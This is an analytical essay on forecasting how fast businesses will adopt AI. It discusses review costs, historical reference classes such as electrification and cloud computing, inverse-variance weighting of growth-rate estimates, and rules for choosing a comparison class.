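Liability is a strong reason to doubt that firms will rapidly expand what they allow AI to do alone, but a weak reason to doubt that more people will consult it. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a treatment plan has missed anything counts as a user, but still makes the decision and takes responsibility for it. Letting the AI decide would need the hospital's agreement, and probably the regulator's and the insurer's.

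Aggressive adopters could still speed up adoption by taking business from cautious firms. New firms can build themselves around a new technology from the start, much as new factories could install a motor on each machine. The computer era offers a precedent for how long this takes. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) found that American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later held 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, so two decades into that era, most employees still worked for older firms. Many of the new firms also had nothing to do with computers, so 42% is closer to an upper limit on the share of jobs at firms built around them.

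Features of the past carry over more clearly to physical work, where industrial uses of AI have much in common with electrification. AI Futures Project concedes that these uses face more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories, although it expects AI to help overcome them.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues more broadly in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that much of AI's value depends on combining it with what people do. He refers to the O-ring model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When every step of a job has to go right, doing one step brilliantly adds little if another is done badly. This matters less where AI can do the whole job, so Cowen's argument is weaker the more often that happens.

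### The cost of checking

Esposito and Zhang include checking in a simple model of when a firm will use AI. Suppose a task takes a person one hour at an hourly wage of w. With AI, it takes k/γ units of computing at price p, where k is how much the task requires and γ is how efficient the AI is. Someone then spends v hours reviewing and correcting the result. Using AI is cheaper if

pk/γ + wv < w

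which means that the computing has to cost less than (1 − v)w.

At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, a task that takes a worker an hour costs the firm $40. If reviewing the AI's work takes 15 minutes, AI is worth using as long as the computing costs less than $30. If review takes 54 minutes, the limit falls to $4. If it takes an hour or more, the firm would not use AI even if the computing were free. More reliable models can solve this problem by shortening review, as can software that does part of the checking, but cheaper models cannot.

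People can misjudge whether AI saves them time. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves.

### Claims that a technology is exempt

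People have claimed before that a new technology would escape the usual delays. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that children of the time would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Investors in the late 1990s valued internet companies as though customers and profits would arrive almost at once, and the Nasdaq index then lost more than three quarters of its value. Most Americans eventually used the internet, but too late to save many of those companies.

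A list of famous mistakes cannot show how often claims that "this time is different" are wrong. Smartphones did spread much faster than landline telephones, reaching mass use in 16 years compared with more than 75, according to Hua. Such claims therefore deserve some probability, and how much should depend on whether they identify an obstacle that no longer exists. The argument that AI can reach an office without new wires does identify one, but the argument that a superhuman AI will persuade regulators to approve it has no track record.

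### How much weight to give history

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between past technologies and AI's own data. If each gives an estimate of the growth rate and a standard deviation for its uncertainty, the standard method is to weight each estimate by one over its standard deviation squared:

r = (r₁/s₁² + r₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here r₁ and s₁ are the estimate and standard deviation from history, and r₂ and s₂ are those from AI. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, except for 0.50, which is the growth rate from the Census Bureau's figures for American firms.

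- **History:** a growth rate of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20. About two thirds of comparable technologies would then fall between 0.10 and 0.50.
- **AI so far:** 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

The historical rate of 0.30 has a standard deviation of 0.20, so it gets a weight of 1/0.20² = 25. The rate from AI's data is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so it gets a weight of 1/0.10² = 100. The combined estimate is (25 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.50)/125 = 0.46, so history makes little difference. If the forecaster were much surer of the historical rate and gave it a standard deviation of 0.05, its weight would rise to 400 and the combined estimate would fall to 0.34.

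The smaller standard deviation is hard to defend. Growth rates for hybrid maize, a single technology in a single country, have a standard deviation of 0.24 across the six states listed earlier, and rates for different technologies should vary at least as much. The AI data may also be less precise than assumed, since the growth rate nearly doubled partway through the period. Raising the standard deviation for the AI data to 0.15 lowers the first combined estimate from 0.46 to 0.43.

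The next table uses each growth rate alone to forecast when half of American firms will use AI. Each forecast starts from 24.6% of firms using AI in early October 2026 and assumes every firm will eventually adopt it. The computer rate comes from Esposito and Zhang's figures for the share of employed Americans who used a computer at work, which rose from 25% in 1984 to 46% in 1993. The cloud computing rate comes from European Commission figures.

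| Source of the growth rate | r per year | Half of US firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power in Britain | 0.05 | About 2050 |
| Computers at work in the US | 0.10 | 2037 |
| Electric power in US factories | 0.13 | 2035 |
| Cloud computing in European firms | 0.16 | Late 2033 |
| Internet use by US adults | 0.36 | Late 2029 |
| AI in US firms so far | 0.50 | End of 2028 |
| Hybrid maize in Iowa | 1.02 | Late 2027 |

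The forecasts are more than 20 years apart, so a forecaster who can choose any precedent could defend almost any date. Combining the precedent with AI's own data narrows the gap considerably. The combined rate of 0.46 gives early 2029, and 0.34 gives early 2030. Replacing the assumed historical rate of 0.30 with electricity's 0.13 moves the date only to mid-2029 if the standard deviation stays at 0.20, but to 2032 if it is 0.05. A forecaster's confidence in the reference class can matter as much as the choice of class.

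These dates leave out two large uncertainties. A ceiling below 100% would delay them or rule them out. And if Patel or Davidson is right, the growth rate could rise sharply as models improve, so dates based on either history or the data so far would be too late.

### Choosing a class before seeing its answer

Forecasters can pick a past technology that fits what they already expect, such as smartphones for rapid change or the dynamo for slow change. Forecasts of when AI will reach human level have the same problem. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* lists ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures among the reference classes that forecasters have used. The best protection against this bias is to make the main choices about the comparison before looking up how fast any technology spread.

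1. **Define the outcome.** "Half of US firms report using AI in the Census Bureau's survey" is a different forecast from "AI assists half of all work hours", and each may need its own reference class. Business software is a sensible class for the number of firms that use AI. For the reorganisation of work, factory electrification is closer.

2. **Name the obstacle, then find cases that share it.** If the forecaster thinks checking will limit the use of AI, the class should consist of technologies whose output needed expert review, whether they spread quickly or slowly. Being "revolutionary" is a poor criterion because it says nothing about what takes time.

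3. **Fix the starting date by a rule.** Esposito and Zhang count from the "first usable product". For AI they choose GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that hardly anyone used at work. On that clock, AI has spread among workers about as fast as the internet did. Bick and colleagues count from ChatGPT, which makes AI faster. For electricity, Esposito and Zhang start in 1896 with the power line from Niagara Falls, although American factories had used electric motors since 1883. This makes electricity look 13 years quicker.

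4. **Include every case that qualifies, and count relatives together.** This means looking for technologies that stalled, and for ones that left few records. Ten European countries adopting the same cloud software are closer to one case than to ten.

5. **Set the weights before calculating the date.** A forecaster who cannot decide between two classes should use both and report a wider range. Changing the weights after seeing the result brings back the freedom that the other rules are meant to remove.

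6. **Say what would discredit the class.** If AI spreads among American firms at the rate of cloud computing in Europe, about 28% of them will be using it in October 2027. AI's own growth rate implies 35%. A forecaster who chose cloud computing and then sees a figure near 35% should give it much less weight, however good the reasons for choosing it seemed.
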